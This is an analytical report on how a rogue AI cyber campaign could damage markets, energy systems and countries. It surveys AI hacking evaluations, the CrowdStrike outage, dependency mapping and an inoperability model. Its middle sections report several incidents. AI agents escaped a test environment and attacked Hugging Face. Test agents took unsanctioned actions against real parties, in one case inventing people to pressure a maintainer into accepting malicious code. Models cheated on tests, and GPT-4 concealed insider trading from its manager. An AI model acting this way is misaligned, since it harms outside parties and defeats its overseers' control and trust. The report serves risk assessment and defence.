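# How damage from a rogue AI cyber campaign could spread through markets, energy systems and countries, and how to limit it

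## The scenario and the terms needed to assess it

A rogue AI cyber campaign is a hypothetical event in which an AI system breaks into a series of computer networks without authority from its developers or operators. The subject draws on AI safety research, which studies how a system might come to act against its operators' wishes, and infrastructure engineering, which studies how the failure of one service, such as electricity, causes others to fail. The two fields have had little to do with each other. Nobody has yet recorded a campaign of this kind against banks and energy companies together, so the evidence about its likely damage comes mostly from accidents and attacks led by people.

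Suppose an AI system that a company uses for some ordinary purpose gains access that nobody meant it to have, and over several days it enters networks in four countries. On a Tuesday morning, a securities trading firm in one country and a payment processor in another lose their main systems within the same hour. In a third, a pipeline company that supplies petrol and diesel to a coastal region can no longer trust the readings from its pumps and shuts the line. A grid operator in the fourth can no longer monitor part of its network, and its staff start running substations by telephone. At first, none of the four victims knows about the others. By the afternoon, investors are selling whatever they can still sell, shops cannot take cards, filling stations have queues, and firms in countries that suffered no intrusion are waiting for money and deliveries.

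Writing on AI risk more often covers the parts of this scenario separately than together. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), a short collection from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, sorts the dangers into bad actors, systemic risks and rogue AI. It places cyberattacks under bad actors, as something people do with AI's help, and a market crash under systemic risks, with the "flash crash" of 2010 as the precedent. Its example of rogue AI is an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4, a 2023 language model, play a stock trader in a simulation and warned it that a tip was inside information. As the pressure for profit rose, GPT-4 traded on the tip anyway and then denied this to its simulated manager. None of the collection's examples combines a rogue AI with a cyberattack.

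Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, comes closer by breaking each risk into a hazard, an event that releases it, and a consequence. For cyber offence, the hazard is a model with offensive capabilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include compromised critical infrastructure and disrupted supply chains. Chin says AI agents could in theory carry out the whole attack with no human involved. But the paper assigns no probabilities or severities, and it classes cyber offence as a "linear" risk, meaning that the harm stays with those directly involved. That description fits an attack on one company but is a poor fit for the four-country scenario, where much of the harm would spread through chains of failure and feedback loops to people who have no dealings with the attacked firms. Each link in such a chain needs its own evidence,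 as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue of catastrophic pathways in general in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

### Rogue AI, as distinct from misuse

A rogue AI is an AI system that takes harmful actions its developers and operators did not authorise. If a criminal gang or a military unit directs a system to attack a pipeline, that is misuse, no matter how much of the work the system does by itself. Chin separates two easily confused questions: whether anyone intended the harm, and whether a human or an AI carried it out.

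Some incidents may be only partly rogue. If a security team uses an AI system to test its own company's defences and the system goes on to break into a supplier without authorisation, the break-in counts as rogue. If a criminal orders an attack on one bank and the system spreads to forty, the attack on the first bank is misuse. Whether the attacks on the other thirty-nine are also misuse depends on what the criminal asked for, which investigators may never find out.

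The distinction matters because misuse and rogue behavior call for different safeguards. For misuse, Chin lists customer identity checks and efforts to detect and disrupt malicious users. These do little when the customer is honest and the system has exceeded its instructions. For AI systems that act on their own, Chin lists visibility into what agents are doing and governance of how companies deploy them. Motives also differ. A ransomware gang generally wants payment, so it has a reason to leave its victim able to pay, and a government has to consider retaliation. An assessor cannot count on either restraint in a rogue system, but it would be equally unwarranted to assume that the system seeks the greatest possible damage, since it might take down a payment network as a side effect of something else.

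Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. These statements are compatible because one company losing control of one system for a week, which is all the scenario requires, is a far smaller event than humanity losing control.

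### Office computing and operational technology

The trading firm and the payment processor run on information technology, meaning servers, databases and office computers. The pipeline company and the grid operator use it too, for billing and planning, but they also have operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. NIST, the US standards agency, defines OT in its 2023 guide to OT security as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

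The usual fixes for an office computer often fail on a controller. An office can reboot a server in the middle of the day, but a plant may be unable to reboot a controller without interrupting the process it controls, so operators have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. NIST puts the life of office equipment at three to five years and that of operational technology (OT) at ten to fifteen, with some systems lasting more than twenty, so some OT runs on software its maker no longer fixes. The equipment may also be at a remote site that is hard for staff to reach. The main risk in office computing is a delay to business, whereas for OT NIST lists loss of life, equipment or production, environmental damage and breaches of regulation.

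Old, unpatched software helps attackers because it stays vulnerable for longer. But much OT is proprietary and adapted to one site, so an attacker who understands one pipeline may not understand the next, whereas one weakness in a common office program can give access to thousands of firms.

### Four kinds of dependency

A dependency is a link between two systems in which one needs the other's output, data, location or decisions to work. Engineers call a two-way link an interdependency. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts these links into four classes. *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* (Lewis and Petit) describes this scheme as still the most widely used in homeland security. The table takes its examples from the 2001 paper.

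| Kind | What one system needs from the other | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Goods or energy | A railway carries coal to a power station, and the power station supplies what the railway needs to run |
| Cyber | Data | A power grid relies on the computerised control system that monitors and operates it |
| Geographic | Nothing, but the two stand close together | A power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge |
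| Logical | A human decision, or a reaction to prices or rules | Cheap petrol sends holidaymakers onto the roads, and the roads clog |

Assessments tend to leave out logical dependencies. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, criticise analysts for treating them as a catch-all for "human factors". Their example is a geopolitical event that increases one operator's risks and so raises the price another operator pays. In the financial half of the scenario, these dependencies may matter more than the other kinds. For example, a bank may stop lending to another bank because of a rumour, even though it has lost no electricity or data. Logical dependencies also occur in the energy half, for instance when a pipeline company stops pumping because it cannot tell whom to bill, even though all its valves work.

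The geographic class is odd in another way, because the power line and the cable share a bridge but neither needs the other. Shared software is the digital equivalent. Two hospitals on different continents, with no dealings between them, can fail in the same minute because both run the same program. Both depend on the company that wrote it, but a map of the links between the hospitals would not show that shared dependence.

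### Common-cause failure, cascade and amplification

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a weakness, and none of them causes another to fail. In a cascade, one system's failure causes the next to fail. *Investigating SCADA Failures in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2014), a study of industrial control systems, gives the 2003 blackout in North America as its example of a cascade. The paper traces the blackout to a software bug in the alarm system of an Ohio control room. The loss of power then interrupted communications, water supply and air traffic. Amplification is feedback that makes the final loss larger than the initial shock. In the flash crash of May 2010, as Chin recounts, one very large sell order set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms, and US share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded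 in less than half an hour.

Engineers also call a disruption an "escalating failure" when it worsens a separate disruption elsewhere. For example, a telephone outage can slow the repair of a power line that a storm brought down. This differs from amplification, which requires a feedback loop.

The distinction matters when choosing protection. A second server of the same make is nearly useless against a common cause, because it will crash alongside the first. Using different makes helps, as does installing changes on a few machines before the rest. A waterworks whose pumps have lost power needs a generator or a full tank instead, and its control network needs a barrier to stop problems spreading from neighbouring systems. In a falling market, selling can continue even when every computer works properly and every link carries correct prices. The remedy is a rule that interrupts the feedback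 loop, such as a circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices move beyond a set limit.

*Cascading Effects of Common-Cause Failures in Critical Infrastructures* reports that, according to empirical studies, common-cause failures can do as much damage as long chains of dependent failures, or more. Much planning concentrates on cascades, which may therefore be a mistake. An intelligent attacker can exploit one shared weakness everywhere, which would make the first day of the campaign a true common-cause failure. It could also find a different weakness at each of the four victims and attack them all at the same hour. The failures would then be simultaneous without any shared weakness, and variety of software would slow the attacker but not stop it.

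### The CrowdStrike outage as a test case

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a US company whose security software runs on business computers, crashed more than 8.5 million Windows devices (Dumitru, 2026, *CrowdStrike Cyber-Case*). The fault was an out-of-bounds read, in which a program tries to read memory beyond the area set aside for it. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) notes that this type of error ranks sixth among the most common software weaknesses of 2024, and that a faulty policy update at Google Cloud a year later caused a smaller worldwide outage in a similar way.

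The crashes themselves were a clear case of common-cause failure, since computers at one organization did not bring down those at another. The effects then cascaded from the affected organizations to their customers. That day, Fortune (2024) reported grounded flights around the world, a suspension of operations at the Dutch airline KLM, and the cancellation of all non-urgent visits at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital system in Massachusetts. There was little amplification. CrowdStrike's shares fell by as much as 20% before the market opened and were down about 9% by mid-afternoon, which looks like investors repricing one company.

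*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by Parametrix, an insurance firm that monitors cloud services, gives the most detailed estimate of the cost. It puts the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Direct loss means lost revenue and extra expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. About 125 of the companies were affected. Health care lost $1.94 billion, banking $1.15 billion and the six airlines about $860 million, while 130 manufacturers lost $36 million in total. The airlines lost roughly 46 cents per $100 of annual revenue, and the manufacturers a tenth of a cent. Exposure explains part of the gap, since all six airlines had affected computers. Timing probably explains more of it, because an airline cannot sell Friday's seats again, while a factory can often make up Friday's output the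 following week.

The published estimates do not cleanly separate losses caused by the shared software from losses caused by dependence on systems that had failed. Parametrix mentions a cascade of delays that added to the direct losses, affecting the companies and those downstream of them, but does not estimate their size. A workable test is whether a firm would have lost money even if all its own computers had kept running. By this test, a hospital's losses from crashed machines belong to the common cause, while the losses of a hotel that stood half empty because its guests' flights never left belong to the cascade. The $5.4 billion total excludes the hotel's losses unless its chain is in the Fortune 500 and had crashed computers too. Even within the total, the two kinds of loss are mixed, because an airline's losses include flights that could not leave when one crashed system held up others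 that worked.

Worldwide figures do not isolate the losses from the cascade. Parametrix's chief executive put the global loss at around $15 billion, according to TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions*, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites estimates reaching $10 billion. Subtracting the $5.4 billion Fortune 500 estimate from either figure would leave the cascade mixed with losses at smaller or foreign firms whose own machines crashed. The Fortune 500 estimate is also uncertain. It appeared five days after the outage, and Delta Air Lines' chief executive then told CNBC that the incident had cost his company $500 million, as Gorelick (2024) reported. That would be well over half of what Parametrix had allotted to all six airlines, though Delta was preparing to seek compensation and had no reason to understate its loss.

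The CrowdStrike outage is more useful as a rough lower bound on the damage from a hostile campaign than as a forecast. CrowdStrike knew exactly what it had sent out and repaired it in less than a week, and nobody was working against the repair crews. An attacker could keep re-entering the machines, destroy data, or wait for a time when the disruption would do more harm. It could also attack operational technology, where a restart may not restore the equipment. But a hostile campaign could spread through a single program just as the outage did, which disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same morning though nobody was targeting them.

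### The order of an assessment

An assessor of the four-country scenario starts by judging which systems a rogue AI could disable first, then maps what depends on those systems and calculates how far the failures would spread. Next, they estimate losses for financial markets, electricity and fuel, oil spills, and trade within and between countries. These losses overlap, so the assessor must add them up without counting any twice. They can then use the total to choose protective measures to install before an attack and to decide what operators and governments should do to limit the spread during one.

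## Judging what a rogue AI could disable first

Before estimating any loss, an assessor has to answer four separate questions about the attacker. Can an AI system break into ordinary business networks? Can it move from there into operational technology and understand what it finds? Can it do this to many organisations within a few days? Would it do any of this without being instructed to?

A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence of a yes to the others. In 2026, the models with the best record of breaking into networks were following a testing institute's instructions, and the AI tool with the longest list of targets got that list from people. The agents that exceeded their instructions were working on test problems, and none of them is known to have disabled a bank or a power station.

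### Breaking into ordinary networks

The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an AI agent (a model that can run programs and act over many steps) pursues a goal without help. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on AISI's first two ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Each doubling of the computing power used per attempt improved performance by about the same amount, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

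AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. This was a fairly low bar, because the network was small and undefended and the agent started with access to it.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture, and nobody planted a route through it for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that the models were told only to gain administrative control of the research network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra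 succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, one way a model can reach the company's "Critical" class for cyber risk is by being able to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tests nearly the same ability, but only in simulation and under conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A set-up error let the models reach internal services directly, so they effectively started inside the network, though without login credentials. The machines ran automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond.

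The missing security team is probably the most important of these, because 15 hours is a long time to go unnoticed. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, supports this concern. On short individual tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed to beat Zero Energy, scored almost the same on evasion, at 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's description of Zero Energy as hardened. Both tests used the same model, so the difference is probably due to the targets or to how much time each tester allowed.

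Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could on their own compromise some British company networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. The risk to the trading firm and the payment processor in the scenario therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone is watching their networks at night.

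Any answer to this question also goes out of date quickly. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably obsolete.

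### Reaching and understanding operational technology

The evidence is thinner for industrial equipment. AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April 2026, though AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology. By May, the newer version had become the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This is AISI's latest known result on industrial control. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to about 65%, so the result shows that the model can complete the attack but gives almost no information about how often it would succeed. Zero Energy provides no evidence on industrial control because its goal was control of a research company's Windows systems.

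A test with real equipment followed in October. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm that sells security services, built an isolated imitation of a factory with hundreds of devices, including working controllers and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight attack objectives, although the testers gave them only the network's boundaries and no engineering documents. One run went from the network's edge to actions inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found a single supervisory system with live connections to fourteen devices. Through that system, it could send commands to the controllers while showing the factory's operators false readings.

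That is close to what happens to the pipeline company in the scenario. But InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that a person had to approve every exploit and every physical action, so the test does not show an AI system doing this alone. The defences also sometimes worked. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and on one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start. Often, though, the models switched methods or found another way round.

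Frenos, a security vendor, tested only planning, giving ten models information about water and power systems and asking for attack plans. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, while the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did so in 36.2%. But the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and such a plan would fail the first time at a real plant. An agent that can try again may still find the missing step, as one of Booz Allen's models did after it changed the wrong version of an operator's screen and saw no effect.

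In the closest case outside the laboratory, an attacker who had broken into several Mexican government organisations used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map their networks. The AI identified a water-sector management system as a way towards the equipment's controls. Dragos, an industrial security company, found no evidence that the attacker reached those controls.

However, an attacker can stop a plant without understanding how it works. The pipeline company in the scenario shuts down its own line because it cannot trust its readings, and a model does not need to understand how fuel flows to cause that. Wrecking a pump or cutting a region's power for weeks would require knowledge of the specific site and its safety equipment, which none of these tests measured.

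### Attacking many organisations at once

The largest known group of AI agents to attack a real company attacked only one, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym when agents got out of the isolated test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026) reports that the models being tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

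METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored their work. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Only OpenAI could switch the agents off, but its August 2026 incident report says it did not discover that its agents were the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It then moved to contain them.

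Evidence of attacks on many targets comes from campaigns that people direct. In July 2026 a Chinese security engineer released ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which companies authorise break-ins to find their own weaknesses. ARTEX has no AI model of its own. It connects to outside models, including Claude, GPT and Chinese models such as DeepSeek, which turn a typed goal into commands and carry them out. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and other hackers had been using it since at least August against banks, energy companies, hospitals and others. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The tool also generates a lot of suspicious network traffic, which alert defenders may notice.

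Several reports overstate the success of ARTEX, an AI hacking tool. After compromising ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service, attackers went on to target its customers. Some accounts say they gained access to more than 2,250 customer systems, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that this figure counts attempted sign-ins. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The same article says that Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* puts that group's breaches at about 140 in 11 days, which is difficult to reconcile with iAfrica's count. On the lower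 counts, attackers compromised roughly 5% to 7% of the organisations they targeted. At that rate, a campaign against a few thousand organisations would still compromise a hundred or more. The ConnectWise customers also shared a supplier, as the victims of the CrowdStrike outage did, but the harm to them was deliberate.

Money is unlikely to be what limits a rogue AI's attacks. At $168 each, a thousand runs like those on Zero Energy would cost $168,000, though AISI's runs all attacked the same network and so don't show how a model would fare against a thousand different ones. The more serious constraint is where the attacking model can run. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that the best current models need massive data centres, and that little of the world's computing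 infrastructure could host them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks a system could overcome this constraint by arranging to run on a cloud provider's machines, beyond its developer's reach.

In an intermediate case, Amazon's decoy machines recorded ARTEX agents stealing the credentials that customers use to pay for commercial AI models. The search for more credentials was then charged to the stolen ones. An operation like this needs no data centre, but the AI company can cancel the credentials once it notices. The company could not cut off an open-weight model running on someone else's hardware. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

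### Acting without instructions

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of their own test systems through an anonymity network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with live internet access and the developers' safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took such action in about one in five of its runs, but most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

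In the worst of these cases, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

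AISI attributes much of the behaviour to its own set-up. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it had no legitimate way to finish. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The set-up cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still behaved the same way. AISI also cannot yet say how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people.

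Three days after that alert, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported similar failures at Anthropic. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model did break into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

Simulations suggest that newer models do not always behave better than older ones. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra that month with its cyber filters off. The model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Milder rule-breaking is common. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports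 that all five models AISI checked had cheated on its cyber tests.

These results cover a narrower case than the scenario. In each real incident, people had given the system a hacking task, and it went on to hack something else. The scenario begins with a system that a company uses for ordinary work, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. As far as the published accounts show, none of these agents set out to disable a service either.

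### What AI contributed to the attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers caused physical damage in 2026, but nobody has shown that AI helped them. In France, hackers tampered with supermarket refrigeration, spoiling food and starting fires. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that Iran had used "a Chinese model" to do this. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that he offered no evidence and that Chinese state media denied the link. In the six months to October, attackers also disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed these water and power incidents to AI.

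In the known ARTEX attacks, by contrast, AI certainly did much of the work, and the main reported result was stolen data or unauthorised access. The stolen data included personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions and about 8.2 million records taken by a South Korean gang. An assessor who combines the two groups of incidents would describe an AI attacker that floods water systems, and no such attacker is yet known.

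In a third kind of disruption, defenders damaged their own systems, and AI may have contributed. Outages that autumn cut off Microsoft e-mail in 70 countries, stopped all air traffic in the United States and disrupted a classified network at the National Security Agency. US officials blamed a rush to update software, according to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a Financial Times investigation. Organisations were using AI to find flaws faster than they could safely fix them.

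### Amodei's warning and the replies to it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that models like Mythos Preview could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he went much further, warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. According to Gulf News, he meant a botnet, a network of AI bots linked by malware, that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and more as models improve. His main evidence was the attack on Hugging Face. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so his warning has not yet been tested.

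Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, thinks that talk of rogue AI distracts from the states and criminals who already use AI to attack. Attacks on industrial equipment used to take rare expertise and months of planning, but Lee says hackers can now have a language model read the equipment manuals and study past accidents. Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”* quotes him as agreeing with Amodei that people will die, but "for other reasons". The record of physical attacks supports Lee's emphasis on human attackers, but the July incidents are evidence against planning only for them.

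Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of a French telecoms group, tracked 7,500 cases of cyber extortion in the first nine months of 2026 and found that none was an automated attack led by AI. This is the best evidence that such attacks were still rare, but the count covers only extortion, so it would leave out an episode like the one involving Hugging Face, and it ends in September, before most of the known ARTEX cases. Later that autumn David Kennedy, a former NSA hacker, described how more than 30 AI agents took 14 minutes to overwhelm a company's defences, steal its data and lock its files for ransom. Enikos, a Greek news site relaying a Washington Post argument, stresses that people were using the agents to commit a robbery. Orange's finding may therefore still hold for attacks that no person directs, but it is already doubtful for attacks that AI mostly carries out.

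Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, attributes the Hugging Face attack to negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. Vishal Misra of Columbia University says the agents did exactly what OpenAI had trained them to do, in a badly secured environment. Both may well be right about the cause, but the attack still counts as rogue in the sense used here because OpenAI had not authorised it. Careless operators also make such attacks more likely. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all let agents reach real targets between April and July 2026. If organisations that specialise in AI make this mistake, an assessor can hardly assume that an ordinary company will avoid it.

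The oldest objection has held up least well. In 2025 John Halstead, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in Transformer's article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that attacking vital infrastructure set "a very high capability bar", because it requires many different tasks and a lot of independent action in unfamiliar surroundings. In the same article, the security technologist Bruce Schneier said that the results of telling an AI to break into a network were "not zero, but they're not great". Zero Energy tested almost exactly that, and two models passed in every completed run. Halstead's doubt still stands for the most secure systems and for live industrial sites, where nobody has published a comparable result.

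### What would probably fail first

The evidence suggests that a rogue AI could first disable the office systems of organisations with old software and nobody monitoring them, along with any supplier that many of them share. Schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software and build defences. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, describes his reasonable worst case as an accidental, runaway attack that involves some AI, though it is probably not fully automated, and spreads through weak infrastructure around the world. In such an attack, ambulances turn back, schools cannot pay their bills and shops cannot take payments.

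In the four-country scenario, this makes the payment processor a more likely first victim than the grid operator, provided the processor has only ordinary security. The pipeline is the next most likely, because its owners may shut it down themselves once they doubt the readings on their screens. The least supported part of the scenario is an AI system cutting off a grid operator's view of its network without human help, on the same morning as the other three attacks.

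| Question | Shown | Plausible | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it break into ordinary networks? | Two models took over a hardened simulated network, starting from inside it | Unaided break-ins at some poorly monitored companies | Reliable entry from outside, past an active security team |
| Can it reach and understand operational technology? | One model completed a small simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and models met all eight goals in a test factory with human approval | False or doubtful readings that lead an operator to shut down | Lasting damage to a working plant without human help |
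| Can it attack many targets at once? | About 700 agents attacked one company, and people used an AI tool against more than 200 organisations | A hundred or more break-ins through a shared supplier | A campaign in which the AI picks the targets and disables services in several countries |
| Would it act without instructions? | Agents attacked real organisations outside the scope of hacking tests | Similar overreach by AI security tools in commercial use | A system doing ordinary office work that turns to hacking, or one that sets out to disable a service |

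## Mapping dependencies and calculating how failures spread

If the payment processor and the pipeline company, the most likely early victims, have both stopped operating, the damage then depends on who needs them, how badly and how soon. An assessor records these dependencies in a map, then uses a model to calculate how far the failures will spread. The available models give conflicting results, sometimes about whether an extra connection between two systems makes them safer or more fragile.

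### Drawing a dependency map

A dependency map lists services, such as card payments or diesel deliveries, with an arrow to each one from everything it needs. Services make better entries than companies because a company can lose one service, such as billing, and keep another. For each arrow, the assessor notes how long the service can run without that input and who else relies on the same supplier. The table shows part of a map for one region, with invented figures.

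| Service | What it needs | How long it lasts without it | Supplier, and who else relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Mains electricity | 2 days, on a diesel generator | The regional grid, which also powers the pipeline |
| Card payments | Data links | Minutes | A telecoms company that also serves the grid operator |
| Pipeline | Readings it can trust | Minutes | A software maker with two other pipelines as customers |
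| Filling stations | Fuel deliveries | 3 days | The pipeline, which also carries diesel for generators |
| Power station | Fuel | 10 days | The pipeline |

If the pipeline stops for two days, the power station is unaffected, and the filling stations run dry only if worried drivers empty them early. If it stops for two weeks, the power station and the filling stations both fail. The times in the third column can mislead, though, because each applies only if everything else still works. The payment processor's generator burns diesel that comes through the pipeline, and the pipeline's pumps run on electricity, so in a long power cut the processor may be unable to refill its tank.

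The last column is for identifying common-cause failures like the CrowdStrike outage, which arrows between the victims would not show. An assessor should look for any name that appears more than once, then ask those suppliers whom they depend on. Some links involve neither goods nor data. *Identifying and Analyzing Dependencies in and among Complex Cyber Physical Systems* describes several alternative checklists, one of which includes budgetary and market links.

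No single group knows enough to map all the dependencies. *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems* (Haimes, 2006) describes an exercise in which about 60 experts listed the sources of risk to industrial control systems. They worked in four teams, which took the viewpoints of attackers, owners and operators, vendors, and policymakers. The detailed entries on the four lists overlapped by less than 10%, so a map drawn by operators alone would probably leave out much of what an attacker would look for. The map should include links such as the supervisory system that led an AI model to the controllers in Booz Allen's test factory.

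### The inoperability model

A map shows which services a failure can reach but not how much each would lose. Yacov Haimes, an engineer at the University of Virginia, and his colleague Jiang proposed a way to calculate this in 2001, in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*. They adapted the input-output model of the economist Wassily Leontief, which records how much each industry buys from the others. Their version tracks inoperability, the share of a sector's normal output that it cannot deliver, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (stopped). The equation is

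q = Aq + c

where q is the list of final losses, c is the list of losses that the attack causes directly, and A is a table of coefficients giving the share of one sector's loss that passes to another. If electricity depends on fuel with a coefficient of 0.2, a 50% loss of fuel takes 10% off electricity output.

Take an invented economy with three sectors, in which an attack directly removes 30% of the fuel supply:

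- electricity loss = 0.2 × fuel loss + 0.1 × payments loss
- fuel loss = 0.4 × electricity loss + 0.1 × payments loss + 0.3
- payments loss = 0.3 × electricity loss

*Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) sets out a way to solve these equations in rounds. The fuel loss first takes 6% off electricity. The electricity loss then takes a further 2.4 points off fuel and 1.8% off payments, and those losses take a little more off electricity. Each round adds less than the one before, and the totals settle at the values in the middle column below. Payments lose output even though they use no fuel directly. The right-hand column shows the result of doubling every coefficient for the same attack.

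| Sector | Final loss | Final loss with every coefficient doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 32.9% | 51.6% |
| Electricity | 6.8% | 23.4% |
| Payments | 2.0% | 14.1% |

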